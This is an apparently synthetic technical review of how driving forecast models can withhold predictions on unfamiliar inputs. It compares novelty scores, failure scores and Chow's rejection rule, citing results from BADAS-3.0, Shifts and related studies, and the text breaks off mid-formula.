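# Abstention and out-of-distribution gating in safety-critical forecasting models

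## Forecasting models in cars and the option to abstain

A forecasting model in a car uses the last few seconds of sensor data to predict where nearby road users will go in the next few seconds, what path the car itself will follow, or whether a crash is coming. Developers train such models on recorded driving. The forecast can be badly wrong when the road, weather or camera differs from those in the recordings, and a wrong forecast has the same form as a correct one. Abstention means withholding a forecast instead of acting on it, and a gate is the mechanism that decides whether to use or withhold it. Work on gates draws on research in out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data, and failure prediction, which looks for inputs on which the model will err.

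*BADAS-3.0* (Goldshmidt, Scott and Niccolini, 2026) reports a failure of this sort. Its model uses two seconds of video from one forward-facing camera to estimate the car's speed, the path it has just driven, the risk of a collision and six possible paths for the next 6.4 seconds. On recordings from Waymo, a driverless-car company whose camera was not used in training, the model's speed estimates were about 0.76 of the true speed. The error was regular enough to correct with a single factor. The researchers divided the sum of the true speeds in ten clips by the sum of the estimates, and multiplied later estimates by the result, about 1.28. This raised the estimates to 0.97 of the true speed and reduced the mean error from 1.68 to 0.70 metres per second.

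None of the model's outputs flagged the Waymo camera as unfamiliar. The paper uses the word "gate" for a calibration rule that applies the correction factor only if it differs from one by more than 5 per cent and by more than twice its standard error. The rule needs ten clips with known true speeds, so it helps whoever installs the camera but gives a car already in traffic no warning unless the car has a second speed reading to compare. A separate module that joins clips into longer drives outputs a standard deviation for its steering corrections, but only to weight overlapping clips against each other.

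### From a two-second clip to a forecast

A path prediction model outputs a list of future positions, or often several alternative lists. Researchers usually score it by average displacement error, the mean distance in metres between the predicted and true positions. When a model predicts several paths, they often score only the most accurate one, which overstates the model's accuracy because a car can drive only one path.

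Collision anticipation returns a single number. Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025), in *BADAS*, the first paper in the series, define it as

p(t) = P(the filming car has a collision within τ seconds | frames 1 to t).

The definition excludes crashes that do not involve the filming car, such as one two lanes away. When the researchers relabelled an older benchmark called DAD, they found that 92 per cent of its usable accidents were of this kind. They also count near misses as positive examples in training, so a high score means either a collision or an emergency manoeuvre to avoid one. There is little time to weigh such a forecast. Ten annotators with defensive-driving certificates watched 726 collisions and marked when they would have started to react, and the median was 1.70 seconds before impact.

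BADAS-3.0 performs both tasks from the same clip. It takes 16 frames, eight per second, each shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels. The encoder, a network of about a billion parameters, cuts the clip into 2048 blocks, each 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep, and turns every block into a list of 1408 numbers. Forty layers then revise each list using the others, producing the clip's latent representation. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) describes such representations as compressed summaries of what the sensors record. In BADAS-3.0 the compression is slight, since the clip holds about 3.1 million colour values and the representation about 2.9 million numbers. The representation is useful because it encodes motion and layout in a form from which a small network can estimate a speed or a path.

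The small networks are the output heads, four of them, with fewer than 18 million parameters between them. The speed head pools the representation and returns one number. The risk head does much the same for the collision score, which it learned largely by imitating an earlier model in the series. The trajectory head returns six sequences of 64 accelerations and curvatures, one pair for every tenth of a second, and a simple vehicle model rolls each sequence out into a path. The speed at each step is

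v(t+1) = max(0, v(t) + a(t)·Δt),

where a(t) is the acceleration and Δt the tenth of a second. The distance covered in each step follows from that speed.

The recursion needs a starting speed, so the camera problem also affects the predicted path. If the true speed is 15 metres per second and the speed head returns 11.4, a path at constant speed falls about 23 metres short after 6.4 seconds, even if every acceleration and curvature is right. On the Waymo recordings, most of the path error came from the speed estimate. The best of the six paths missed by 3.19 metres on average with the model's own speed estimate, by 1.52 metres after the ten-clip correction, and by 1.00 metre with the speed from a sensor.

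A prediction head computes a value for any input. Even a clip filmed through a muddy lens yields a speed, six paths and a risk score, and a risk score near zero could mean either an empty road or an unreadable image. *Forecasting the Past* (2026), a paper on path prediction, warns that models are likely to make overconfident wrong predictions in unfamiliar scenes. Checking the camera image for anomalies helps only in part. Guo and Su (2025) point out in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* that the planner acts on the predicted future rather than the image, so a wrong forecast can pass a check that looks at single frames.

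### What counts as unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution if it could have come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it could not. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) observe that only the training examples themselves are indisputably in-distribution. Whether any other input counts depends on where one sets the boundary. When they brightened the test photographs of a standard image-recognition benchmark step by step, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94 per cent to 80, then 55, then 38, although no step clearly took the photographs out of the distribution.

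OOD is also easy to confuse with the operational design domain (ODD), the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which the maker designed the system. Engineers write down the ODD, whereas the training distribution depends on what the recordings contain. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a study of runway detection for landing aircraft, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) use "OOD threat" only for inputs that are inside the ODD but outside the training distribution. For a car, that might be fog at dusk on a road type that the maker permits but the training set barely covers. A check of speed, position and weather against the ODD would not flag it.

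Inputs can depart from the training data in several ways, and the differences matter for a gate.

- **Changed appearance.** The scene is ordinary but looks different: another camera, fog, low sun, a dirty lens. Researchers call this covariate shift.
- **New objects.** Something enters the scene that the training data lack or hardly contain, such as a deer or an overturned trailer.
- **New behaviour.** Every object is familiar and any single frame may look normal, but the movement is not: a car reversing along a motorway, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

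Dario and colleagues group new objects and atypical interactions together as semantic shift. The distinction between them is useful in forecasting because a gate that examines frames one at a time is unlikely to detect behaviour that shows only over time. A new object is also less certain to cause an error in forecasting than in image classification. A classifier that knows only cats and dogs cannot label a frog correctly, but a collision model does not have to identify a deer and may still predict a high risk because something large is approaching.

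A forecast can be uncertain even without distribution shift. Uncertainty that would shrink with more data is called epistemic, and animals on the road are a likely example. In *Beyond the Beep*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026) enlarged their collection from 40,000 labelled videos to 178,500 and searched specifically for rare scenes, including animal crossings. The share of animal incidents that the model flagged in advance rose from 66.1 to 78.9 per cent. They also changed the architecture and training, so the gain may not come from data alone, and animals remained the hardest of their ten groups of rare scenes.

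Other uncertainty would remain however much the developers recorded, because the clip does not determine what happens next. For example, a car waiting at a junction without indicating could turn either way. This aleatoric uncertainty is why BADAS-3.0 predicts six paths instead of one. On held-out clips from the camera set-up that supplied most of its path-prediction training examples, the best of the six paths was off by 0.93 metres on average, while the path the model ranked first was off by 2.73 metres. Part of that gap comes from poor ranking, and part must come from drivers who could have done either thing. There is no reason to expect a measure of unfamiliarity to flag such clips, since cars often wait at junctions without indicating.

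### Unfamiliar and wrong are different things

The model behind the BADAS-3.0 speed results was trained on cameras with focal lengths between 0.48 and 0.60 of the frame width. For cameras with a narrower field of view, Goldshmidt and colleagues padded or cropped the frames to match the field of view of a training camera before running the model.

| Test recordings | Focal length / frame width | Mean speed error (m/s) | After ten labelled clips (m/s) |
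|---|---|---|---|
| PhysicalAI-AV (a training camera) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| nuScenes | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Argoverse 2 Sensor | 1.09 to 1.15 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Waymo | 1.08 | 1.68 | 0.70 |
| KITTI | within 0.48 to 0.60 | 3.22 | 0.56 |

The nuScenes camera's focal length lies outside the training range, yet the model estimated speeds from its footage as accurately as from a camera it had trained on. KITTI's focal length lies inside the range, but its results were the worst of all. A gate that scored cameras by focal length would therefore have withheld good estimates on nuScenes and passed bad ones on KITTI. However, KITTI is familiar only in focal length. The model trained on no KITTI footage, and the images may differ in other ways. This is a practical difficulty for any score, because it measures some aspects of familiarity and misses others. The calibration rule has limits too. The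 original error in the past-path estimate for the PhysicalAI-AV camera was small, and the rule made the estimate 17.5 per cent worse in a held-out check.

Guérin and colleagues give an example to which the objection does not apply. One of their image classifiers misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Because training images are in-distribution, a perfect OOD detector would have let all 127 through.

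A model's scope is the set of inputs on which it is right. An ideal failure detector rejects exactly the inputs outside the scope, while an ideal OOD detector rejects exactly the inputs outside the training distribution. The scope and the training distribution overlap but are not identical. The scope also changes whenever developers retrain or replace the model, while the training distribution does not depend on the choice of network. A forecast path is never exactly right, so defining the scope of a driving model requires choosing an error tolerance. For example, *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) counts a planned path as failed when its average displacement error exceeds two metres.

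Even perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs does not amount to detection of errors. Guérin and colleagues knew which of their test images came from outside the training distribution, so they could simulate a flawless OOD detector and count the classifier errors it caught. They did this for 54 combinations of data and network. When the outside images showed entirely new classes, the easiest case for such a detector, it typically missed more than 7 per cent of the errors. With altered brightness, blur or deliberate attacks, it missed more and also rejected many correct answers. These percentages should not be applied to cars, because they depend on how the researchers mixed familiar and unfamiliar images, and the images were small photographs, not traffic. The distinction between detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors still applies to cars.

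In driving, models tend to perform worse on unusual inputs, but the link is loose. Advani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the latent representations of LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from camera images, and scored each new frame by how improbable its representation was. The best version ranked a random frame with poor lane geometry above a random good one 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is much too weak to treat the score as a probability of failure, and Advani and colleagues say explicitly that it is not one.

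### The gate: a score, a threshold and an action

A gate assigns a number s(x) to each input x and compares it with a threshold θ. The system uses the forecast if s(x) ≤ θ. Otherwise, it withholds the forecast and does something else.

The score comes in two main types. A novelty score measures how unusual the input or its latent representation is compared with the training data, and needs no record of past errors. A failure score estimates how likely or how large the error is, and must be trained on cases where the model went wrong. Advani and colleagues cite earlier work on path prediction by Wiederer and colleagues, who tried both types on one frozen encoder and found that the novelty score picked out new scenarios, while the failure score was better at predicting error. Which one suits a gate depends on whether its designers want to guard against unfamiliar scenes in themselves or bad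 forecasts from any cause.

The threshold trades availability against safety. Suppose a model makes 1,000 forecasts, 60 of them bad, and the gate withholds 100, of which 40 are bad. Coverage, the share of forecasts let through, is 90 per cent. Selective risk, the error rate among those let through, falls from 6 per cent to about 2.2, but the car also loses 60 good forecasts. A stricter threshold lowers coverage further, and it lowers selective risk only if the score helps predict which forecasts are bad.

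The drawbacks of abstaining depend on the fallback, the action the system takes when it abstains. Advani and colleagues list three things a system can do with a doubtful output: reject it, defer it, or examine it further. All three have drawbacks, and the most cautious response can be the most disruptive. In the BADAS-3.0 tests on real dashcam incidents, a control that braked hard every time avoided the hazard in 98 of 100 cases, but it also produced a false alarm in 93 per cent of the matching clips in which no hazard had yet appeared. Abstaining is worthwhile only when the expected harm from a bad forecast outweighs the drawbacks of the fallback.

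The consequences of abstaining depend heavily on who is driving. With driver assistance, up to Level 2 on SAE International's automation scale, the driver remains responsible and must supervise throughout. If a collision-warning model abstains, the driver may not know that the warning is unavailable, because the system is silent both when it withholds an alert and when the road is clear. The system has to signal the gap so that the driver can compensate, but drivers will soon stop paying attention if it does so too often. In driverless operation, nobody in the car is watching the road, so the vehicle needs a fallback manoeuvre, such as slowing down or pulling over, that it can complete without the discarded forecast.

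## Measuring how unfamiliar a latent representation is

To build a novelty score, developers run the training recordings through the encoder once and store a description of the resulting latent representations. The car compares each new representation with that description as it drives. The scores differ mainly in the form of the description, which may be a centre and a spread, a full probability density, the representations themselves, or another network fitted to them.

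In the formulas below, z, a list of d numbers, is the latent representation of an input x. A higher score means a less familiar input unless otherwise noted. An encoder like the one in BADAS-3.0 returns thousands of lists per clip, so developers would normally average them into one before scoring.

### Mahalanobis distance

Suppose μ is the mean of the training representations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

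d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

If the numbers vary independently, this amounts to dividing each squared deviation from the mean by its variance and adding the results. For example, if two numbers have mean (0,0) and variances 4 and 0.25, the point (3,0) has a squared distance of 9/4 = 2.25, and the point (0,2) has a squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16. The point (0,2) is closer to the mean in ordinary distance, but it is four standard deviations away because the training data vary little in that direction, while (3,0) is only one and a half standard deviations away. If the training data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, about a third of them are further from the mean than (3,0) by this measure, and only about one in 3,000 is further than (0,2).

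The score takes little computation because the car multiplies by one stored matrix, which requires about 16,000 multiplications when d is 128. Fitting the matrix is harder. When d is 1408, the matrix has almost a million distinct entries, and the developers need far more than 1408 training clips to estimate them. The score's scale also depends on d, because the average squared distance of the training data equals the number of dimensions. A squared distance of 16 is therefore extreme when d is 2 but would be unusually low when d is 128.

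The typical failure of Mahalanobis distance comes from describing all the training data with a single ellipse. Driving data probably form clusters, such as motorways, city streets and car parks, and a point in the empty space between clusters can lie very close to the overall mean. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Deep Neural Network Latent Space Uncertainty* (Arnez, Radermacher and Terrier, 2023) tested the distance on representations from a network that labels every pixel of an image. The images came from fisheye car cameras, half of them taken through soiled lenses. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.769, and a score based on repeated passes through the same encoder reached 0.946. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random unfamiliar case above a random familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers attribute the gap to the Gaussian assumption. The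 test had only 120 images, and the monitor was trained to interpret each score using 140 labelled soiled images, which the builder of a novelty gate would not normally have.

### Gaussian mixtures

A mixture replaces the single ellipse with several. Each component c has its own mean, covariance and weight φ_c, and the score is the negative logarithm of the combined density:

s(z) = −log Σ_c φ_c N(z; μ_c, Σ_c).

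Suppose the training data in the example above form two equal clusters, centred at (−1.94, 0) and (1.94, 0), each with variance 0.25 in both directions. The overall mean and variances are the same as before, so the Mahalanobis distances do not change.

| Point | Distance from the mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Mixture score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), between the clusters | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
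| (1.94, 0), centre of a cluster | 1.94 | 0.94 | 1.1 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 16 | 16.0 |

By Mahalanobis distance the empty midpoint is the most familiar place of all. The mixture rates it as much stranger than (3,0).

Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) attached such a mixture to a path prediction network in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*. For each road user, the encoder turns the past movement of everyone within 50 metres and the lanes from a map into 128 numbers. The researchers trained the forecasting network first and then froze it, so the gate could not make the forecasts worse. They then fitted six Gaussians to the training representations with expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between assigning representations to Gaussians and re-estimating the Gaussians. The fitted mixture consists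 of 99,078 numbers, nearly all of them covariances. Computing the score took 0.05 milliseconds on a desktop processor. The score and a second module that predicts the size of the error together increased the run time by 5 per cent.

The detection results were weak. The training scenes came from dry days in Moscow, and the score reached an AUROC of 0.568 at picking out scenes from the Shifts dataset with rain, snow or other cities, compared with 0.540 for the best earlier system. Part of the difficulty may be that the network receives positions, speeds and a map rather than images, so snow can show up only through the way people move. The encoder's training also mattered, since the same kind of mixture reached 0.593 when the researchers retrained the network with a fixed spread around each predicted path.

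Another weakness is that the number of components has to be chosen. With too few, the mixture again covers regions that contain no data, and with too many it fits chance details of the training set. Wiederer and colleagues tried eight settings and kept the one with the highest AUROC on a development set that included shifted scenes, so their score indirectly used some unfamiliar examples. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, avoided this by using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a good fit to the familiar data and penalizes extra components.

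### Nearest neighbours

A gate can also do without a fitted shape and keep the training representations themselves. The score is then the distance to the k-th closest of them:

s(z) = ‖z − z₍k₎‖.

This flags the empty midpoint in the example without requiring a guess at the number of clusters. However, the memory and computation it needs grow with the training set. The Moscow data contain 388,406 sequences, and storing a list of 128 numbers for each would take about 200 megabytes. An exhaustive search would need about 50 million multiplications for every road user scored. Approximate search methods reduce the computation but sometimes miss the true nearest neighbour.

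When plain distance fails, it is typically because it treats all d numbers alike, so a number that varies widely for reasons unrelated to driving can outweigh one that matters. If k is 1, a single unusual recording in the training set also makes everything close to it look familiar.

Keser and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour score as one of their baselines for distinguishing images that resemble Cityscapes (street scenes from mostly German cities) from images with unfamiliar objects or weather. Its AUROC was 0.68 on real obstacles in the road, 0.57 on dense synthetic fog, 0.49 on synthetic objects and 0.42 on synthetic rain. These results may be due more to the features than to the nearest-neighbour method, since the baseline used features from an ordinary segmentation network and the researchers' own scores used much richer ones.

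One of those scores averages the similarity to all n training representations instead of looking for the closest:

c(z) = (1/n) Σ_i cos(z, z_i),

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists and a low value means unfamiliar. Keser and colleagues count this as a cost that grows with n, and offer the cosine with the mean representation as a faster substitute. In fact the full average need not be slower. Developers can scale every training representation to length one, average them in advance, and multiply the result by z scaled in the same way. This also shows the limitation of the score, which describes the whole training set by one average direction and so cannot represent separate clusters.

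### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible network g trained to turn the training representations into a standard Gaussian cloud, with mean zero and variance one in every direction. The score is

s(z) = −log N(g(z); 0, I) − log |det J_g(z)|.

The first term measures how far z lands from the center of the cloud. The second corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes space around z, as given by J_g, the matrix of g's derivatives.

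The single-ellipse example is the simplest case. There, g divides the first number by 2 and the second by 0.5. The point (3,0) lands at (1.5,0) and (0,2) lands at (0,4), with squared lengths of 2.25 and 16, exactly the Mahalanobis values. A trained flow does the same with curved transformations. Keser and colleagues used Real-NVP, a design in which each layer splits the list into two parts, leaves z₁ unchanged, and uses it to stretch and shift z₂:

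y₁ = z₁,  y₂ = z₂ · exp(a(z₁)) + b(z₁).

Here a and b are small networks. Such a layer is easy to invert, and its log-determinant is the sum of the values a(z₁). Computing the score at run time takes one pass through these layers and doesn't require searching a stored training set.

Keser and colleagues used encoders from vision foundation models, which are large networks trained on varied images, instead of the driving model's own latent representation. Grounding DINO and CLIP are two examples. They fitted the scores to the features these encoders produced for the Cityscapes training images. Such a monitor works with any driving model, including one whose internals the supplier keeps secret, but the car has to run a second encoder. The figures below are the share of unfamiliar images that still passed when the threshold was set to pass 95 per cent of familiar ones.

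| Unfamiliar images | Grounding DINO, mixture | Grounding DINO, flow | CLIP, mixture | CLIP, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 32% | 16% | 23% | 37% |
| Synthetic objects | 58% | 2% | 53% | 43% |
| Light synthetic fog | 79% | 36% | 76% | 67% |
| Dense synthetic fog | 17% | 0% | 26% | 21% |
| Real night | 10% | 2% | 13% | 23% |
| Real rain | 60% | 35% | 26% | 22% |
| Real snow | 24% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

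With Grounding DINO features, the flow was clearly better than the mixture, but with CLIP features it was worse on real obstacles and at night. A typical way for flows to fail is therefore to fit a particular encoder poorly, and developers cannot easily see this in advance because they have no unfamiliar images to test on. Light fog and real rain remained difficult for most combinations. The night, rain and snow images come from a different collection, so the monitor may have responded partly to the change of camera and location. The synthetic fog does not have this problem because it was added to Cityscapes images.

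Filtering by the flow score did improve performance on a task that the monitor had no information about. Keser and colleagues took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and tested them on street images from India. One network's mean overlap between predicted and true regions was 43.6 per cent on all images, 44.7 per cent on the three quarters most similar to the training data, and 49.4 per cent on the most similar quarter. A gate that discards three quarters of its inputs to gain about six points would be of little use in a car.

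All of these density scores have another weakness, which doesn't show up in a two-dimensional example. A Gaussian density is highest at its mean, but when a representation has 128 numbers, almost no training example lies near the mean. For Gaussian training data, most squared Mahalanobis distances fall within about 30 of 128. A representation with every number at its average would score zero, the most familiar score possible, even though no training example resembled it. A nearly blank image might produce such a representation. A gate can guard against this by flagging unusually low scores as well as high ones.

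### Reconstruction and quantization error

Another way to measure familiarity is to compress the input and see how much is lost. An autoencoder is a pair of networks, an encoder E that compresses and a decoder D that restores, and the score is the reconstruction error

s(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖².

The idea is that a decoder trained only on familiar inputs will restore unfamiliar ones badly. Quantization error is a version of this inside the latent space. The model keeps a codebook of K typical representations e₁ to e_K, replaces each representation with the closest entry, and scores the difference:

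s(z) = min_k ‖z − e_k‖².

If the codebook entries are at the two cluster centres in the earlier example, the error is 1.13 for (3,0), 3.75 for the empty midpoint and 7.75 for (0,2). Computing the error takes K distance calculations per representation. Reconstruction requires a pass through the decoder, which takes a lot of computation if the decoder has to produce images.

*HYDRA* (Nazeri, Card and colleagues, 2026) uses quantization error to steer small ground robots. The model predicts what the robot would see along each of several candidate paths. It penalizes paths whose predicted views fit badly into a codebook of 2048 visual entries, on the assumption that such views lie outside the safe driving in the training data. When the researchers removed the penalty, average collisions per trial rose from 0.20 to 0.50 on a four-legged robot and from 0.20 to 0.60 on a wheeled one. These averages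 are rough because there were only ten trials per setting.

The error also rose when there was no danger. In one test, the researchers commanded a path straight into an obstacle and tracked the error as Hydra predicted the views ahead. The error climbed as the predicted robot approached the obstacle, but it had already risen in front of foliage that the robot could have driven through. Leaves and grass gave errors nearly as large as a real obstacle did, because a codebook of limited size reproduces their fine texture poorly, however often it occurs in the training data. A high error can therefore reflect visual complexity rather than novelty. Nazeri and colleagues expect the opposite mistake with flat walls, which are real obstacles but would give a low error because they are easy to reproduce.

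A car would have the same problem on a tree-lined road. Raising the threshold enough to accept hedges would also let through some strange scenes, and more training footage of hedges would help only if the codebook had enough capacity to represent their detail.

More worryingly, when the predicted path ran into the obstacle, the model replaced the obstacle with open pavement in its predicted views, and the error fell again. The imagined pavement resembled the training data, so it was scored as familiar. A quantization score applied to predicted futures can therefore indicate familiarity because the prediction is wrong. Pedestrians also sometimes disappeared from the predicted views, since they fill only a few pixels and the codebook did not preserve such fine detail.

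Reconstruction error did no better than chance on recorded traffic. In tests on the Shifts data, *Forecasting the Past* reports an AUROC of 0.500 for the error of an autoencoder that reconstructs past paths and 0.490 for one that fills in randomly hidden points. A car driving straight at constant speed is easy to reconstruct in any city and any weather.

### A gradient as the score

*Forecasting the Past* proposes a method that starts from the same encoder as Wiederer and colleagues' mixture. A forecasting model's error would be informative, but nobody can calculate it until the future has happened. The method therefore has the model predict the second half of the observed past, which is already known, from the first half.

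They split the five-second history into 12 and 13 points, stretch each half by interpolation to the length the network expects, and pass the first half through the frozen encoder. A new decoder, trained only for this purpose, predicts the second half as a mixture of Gaussian paths. The loss L_past is the negative log-likelihood of the path that the road user really took. The score is not the loss itself but the length of its gradient with respect to h, the input of the decoder's last layer:

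s(x) = ‖∇_h L_past‖₂.

The gradient measures how strongly the decoder's internal state would have to change to fit what happened. In a simplified case with one predicted position, the loss is e²/(2σ²) + log σ, where e is the error and σ is the decoder's predicted standard deviation. The gradient with respect to the predicted position has size e/σ². An error of 2 metres with σ = 2 gives a loss of 1.19 and a gradient of 0.5, while an error of 0.97 metres with σ = 0.5 gives the same loss and a gradient of 3.9. The gradient can therefore distinguish a confident forecast that missed from a vague one that was roughly right, even when their losses are equal. This may partly explain the results.

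On the Shifts data, the gradient score reached an AUROC of 0.710, compared with 0.568 for the mixture. This comparison is unusually direct because both scores use the same frozen encoder. The loss of the decoder used for the gradient score reached only 0.510. Changing the layer or the task also lowered the AUROC, to 0.602 when the gradient was taken with respect to the latent representation and to 0.506 when the last-layer gradient was applied to the autoencoder. An AUROC of 0.710 means that the score still ranks a shifted scene below a familiar one about 29% of the time.

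Computing the score takes a forward pass and one gradient calculation. In a simple driving simulator, this took 3 to 4 milliseconds per step, compared with 1 millisecond for the driving policy, and fit well within the 100-millisecond cycle. The researchers trained the decoder on 10,000 collision-free episodes, then scored 1,000 safe episodes and, one second before impact, 1,000 episodes that ended in a crash. At intersections, the AUROC was 0.961, compared with 0.643 for the autoencoder. The simulated traffic is much simpler than real traffic, and because the training set contained no crashes, the novel situations were nearly the same as the dangerous ones.

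On Argoverse, another collection of recorded paths, the researchers removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training set and treated the missing manoeuvres as unfamiliar. The AUROC was between 0.703 and 0.792, but unfamiliar paths often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the reverse of the pattern on Shifts. The researchers suspect that training had not converged after they removed so much data, and results varied more from run to run. The reversal is a serious problem for a gate because someone without unfamiliar examples cannot tell whether a high or a low score should trigger abstention. If they choose the wrong direction, the gate will withhold good forecasts and release bad ones.

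### Disagreement among models or latent views

An unfamiliar input can also reveal itself by dividing models that agree on familiar ones. In an ensemble, developers train M models from different starting points and measure the spread of their forecasts ŷ₁ to ŷ_M around the average ȳ:

s(x) = (1/M) Σ_m ‖ŷ_m − ȳ‖².

An ensemble needs M models instead of one, and Wiederer and colleagues put the extra run time of a five-model ensemble at 400 per cent. Ensembles typically fail when their models agree on a wrong answer, since models trained on the same recordings tend to have the same gaps. On the Shifts data, two types of five-model ensemble reached AUROCs of 0.521 and 0.509, slightly below those of single models of the same types. These ensembles averaged each model's confidence in its own paths and did not measure the spread between paths, so they are not a full test of disagreement.

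A variant that takes less computation uses one model and switches off random parts of it. Arnez and colleagues passed each image through the encoder 32 times, blanking out different regions of its last feature map each time, and computed the entropy of the resulting latent values, a measure of how widely they scatter. This entropy is the score that beat Mahalanobis distance on the soiled-camera images. The 32 passes are a lot of computation for a car, although they involve only the encoder.

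Some soiled images gave very high entropy and others very low. For the low-entropy images, the encoder produced nearly the same output every time, even though it had no basis for interpreting them. A gate that flags only high entropy would miss these images. Arnez and colleagues' monitor could catch them because it was trained on labelled soiled images and learned to flag both extremes.

Latent uncertainty representations reduce computation further. *Latent Uncertainty Representations for Video-based Driver Action and Intention Recognition* (Vellenga, Steinhauer et al., 2025) adds several transformation layers to a pre-trained network, each of which turns the features into a slightly different latent representation. The variation among these representations serves as the uncertainty estimate, so the large network has to run only once. The researchers compared the method with eight others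 on four video datasets, in which the task was to recognize what a driver was doing or about to do. It matched the best of them at detecting unfamiliar inputs and took less effort to train and tune than methods that rely on repeated random sampling or on a training procedure that pushes the representations apart. The result may not carry over to traffic forecasting, which is a different task. Because all the representations are computed from the same features, their variation also can't reflect anything unusual in the input that those features have lost.

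### Feature collapse

No score applied to z can recover a difference between inputs that the encoder has discarded. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Zhang, Das and Kumar, 2024) describes feature collapse as the mapping of out-of-distribution inputs to representations similar to those of in-distribution data. In the two-number example, suppose the encoder keeps the first number and discards the second. The point (0,2), previously the strangest in the table, now has the same code as (0,0), and its squared Mahalanobis distance falls from 16 to zero.

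Ordinary training does not require a forecasting network to keep information that does not help it predict the training recordings. If all of those were filmed on dry roads, the latent representation may not capture the shine of a wet surface, even though wetness matters a great deal for braking.

The usual remedy is to make the encoder f preserve distances between inputs, within limits:

L₁‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂‖x₁ − x₂‖.

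The lower limit L₁ prevents collapse by requiring different inputs to have different codes. The upper limit L₂ keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the code. Developers can impose the condition during training in two main ways.

- **Gradient penalty.** The training loss includes a term that keeps the encoder's sensitivity to its input within bounds. This slows training considerably, because every step has to differentiate through a gradient.
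- **Spectral normalization.** The training procedure divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch a vector. This is cheaper, but it works only with residual layers, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. If the correction stretches distances by at most a factor c below one, two inputs stay at least 1 − c times as far apart after the layer as before it, and this supplies the lower limit.

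Franchi et al. note that such constraints are often unstable when developers train deeper networks. Developers also have to choose which distance to preserve. A change in brightness alters every pixel in a camera image, while a child stepping out from behind a parked car alters very few, so an encoder that preserved pixel distances would make the brightness change look more important.

Zhang and colleagues object that distance constraints with small constants can themselves make representations bunch together. If the inputs are Gaussian and the encoder can stretch distances by at most τ, its outputs gather more closely around their mean as τ shrinks. This matters less for scores such as Mahalanobis distance, which divide by the spread of the training data and so cancel out any uniform shrinking. Their alternative drops the distance constraint and places a set of trainable reference vectors,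 called prototypes, in the latent space. It describes each input by its cosine similarity to every prototype, and adds training terms intended to keep the representations informative and distinct. The method needs only one forward pass and did well on image classification and text, but they did not test it on driving.

There is little evidence from driving. Wiederer and colleagues tried a spectral-normalized Gaussian process, one of the scores that rely on these constraints, on their path encoder. Its AUROC was 0.526, below the plain mixture's 0.568. Both are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the comparison does not show whether collapse was the problem.

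Training the encoder on more varied material seems more promising. Keser and colleagues fitted a flow to two encoders with the same architecture, one trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and the other, Grounding DINO, trained on images paired with text. With the threshold set to pass 95 per cent of familiar images, the monitor missed 53 per cent of images with synthetic objects when it used the ImageNet encoder and 2 per cent when it used Grounding DINO. For real obstacles, the figures were 44 and 16 per cent. Learning to find objects from written descriptions should encourage a network to represent a stray tyre or a cow, which learning only to forecast ordinary traffic may not do.

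These remedies address inputs that are unfamiliar by accident. An attacker can also craft unfamiliar inputs that get a low novelty score, so a low score does not protect against a deliberate attack.

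## Training a gate to predict when the forecast will fail

The gate has to decide whether using a forecast would do more harm than withholding it. A failure score addresses that decision more directly than a novelty score does, because developers train the failure score on the model's past errors.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the best way to make this decision for pattern recognition in papers of 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If η_y(x) is the probability that y is the right answer for input x, the most probable answer has an expected cost of 1 − max_y η_y(x). Chow's rule is to abstain when

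1 − max_y η_y(x) ≥ c.

No other rule has a lower average cost, because this one picks the cheaper option for every input.

Suppose the question is whether a crash is coming, and c is 0.2. The system answers yes if the probability is above 0.8, no if it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96. The gate only has to place each input on the correct side of each threshold. If c is above 0.5, the rule never abstains, because the more probable of two answers is wrong at most half the time.

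In a car, missing a crash is much worse than giving a false alarm. If the penalty is 20 for a missed crash, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for abstaining, then the expected penalty is 20p for staying silent and 1 − p for warning, where p is the probability of a crash. Silence has the lowest expected penalty when p is below 0.025, warning when p is above 0.5, and abstaining when p is in between.

For a path or a speed, the rule needs a loss ℓ that grows with the error. *Soft (Gaussian CDE) regression models and loss functions* (2012) gives the general form, which is to abstain when

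E[ℓ(f(x), Y) | x] > c,

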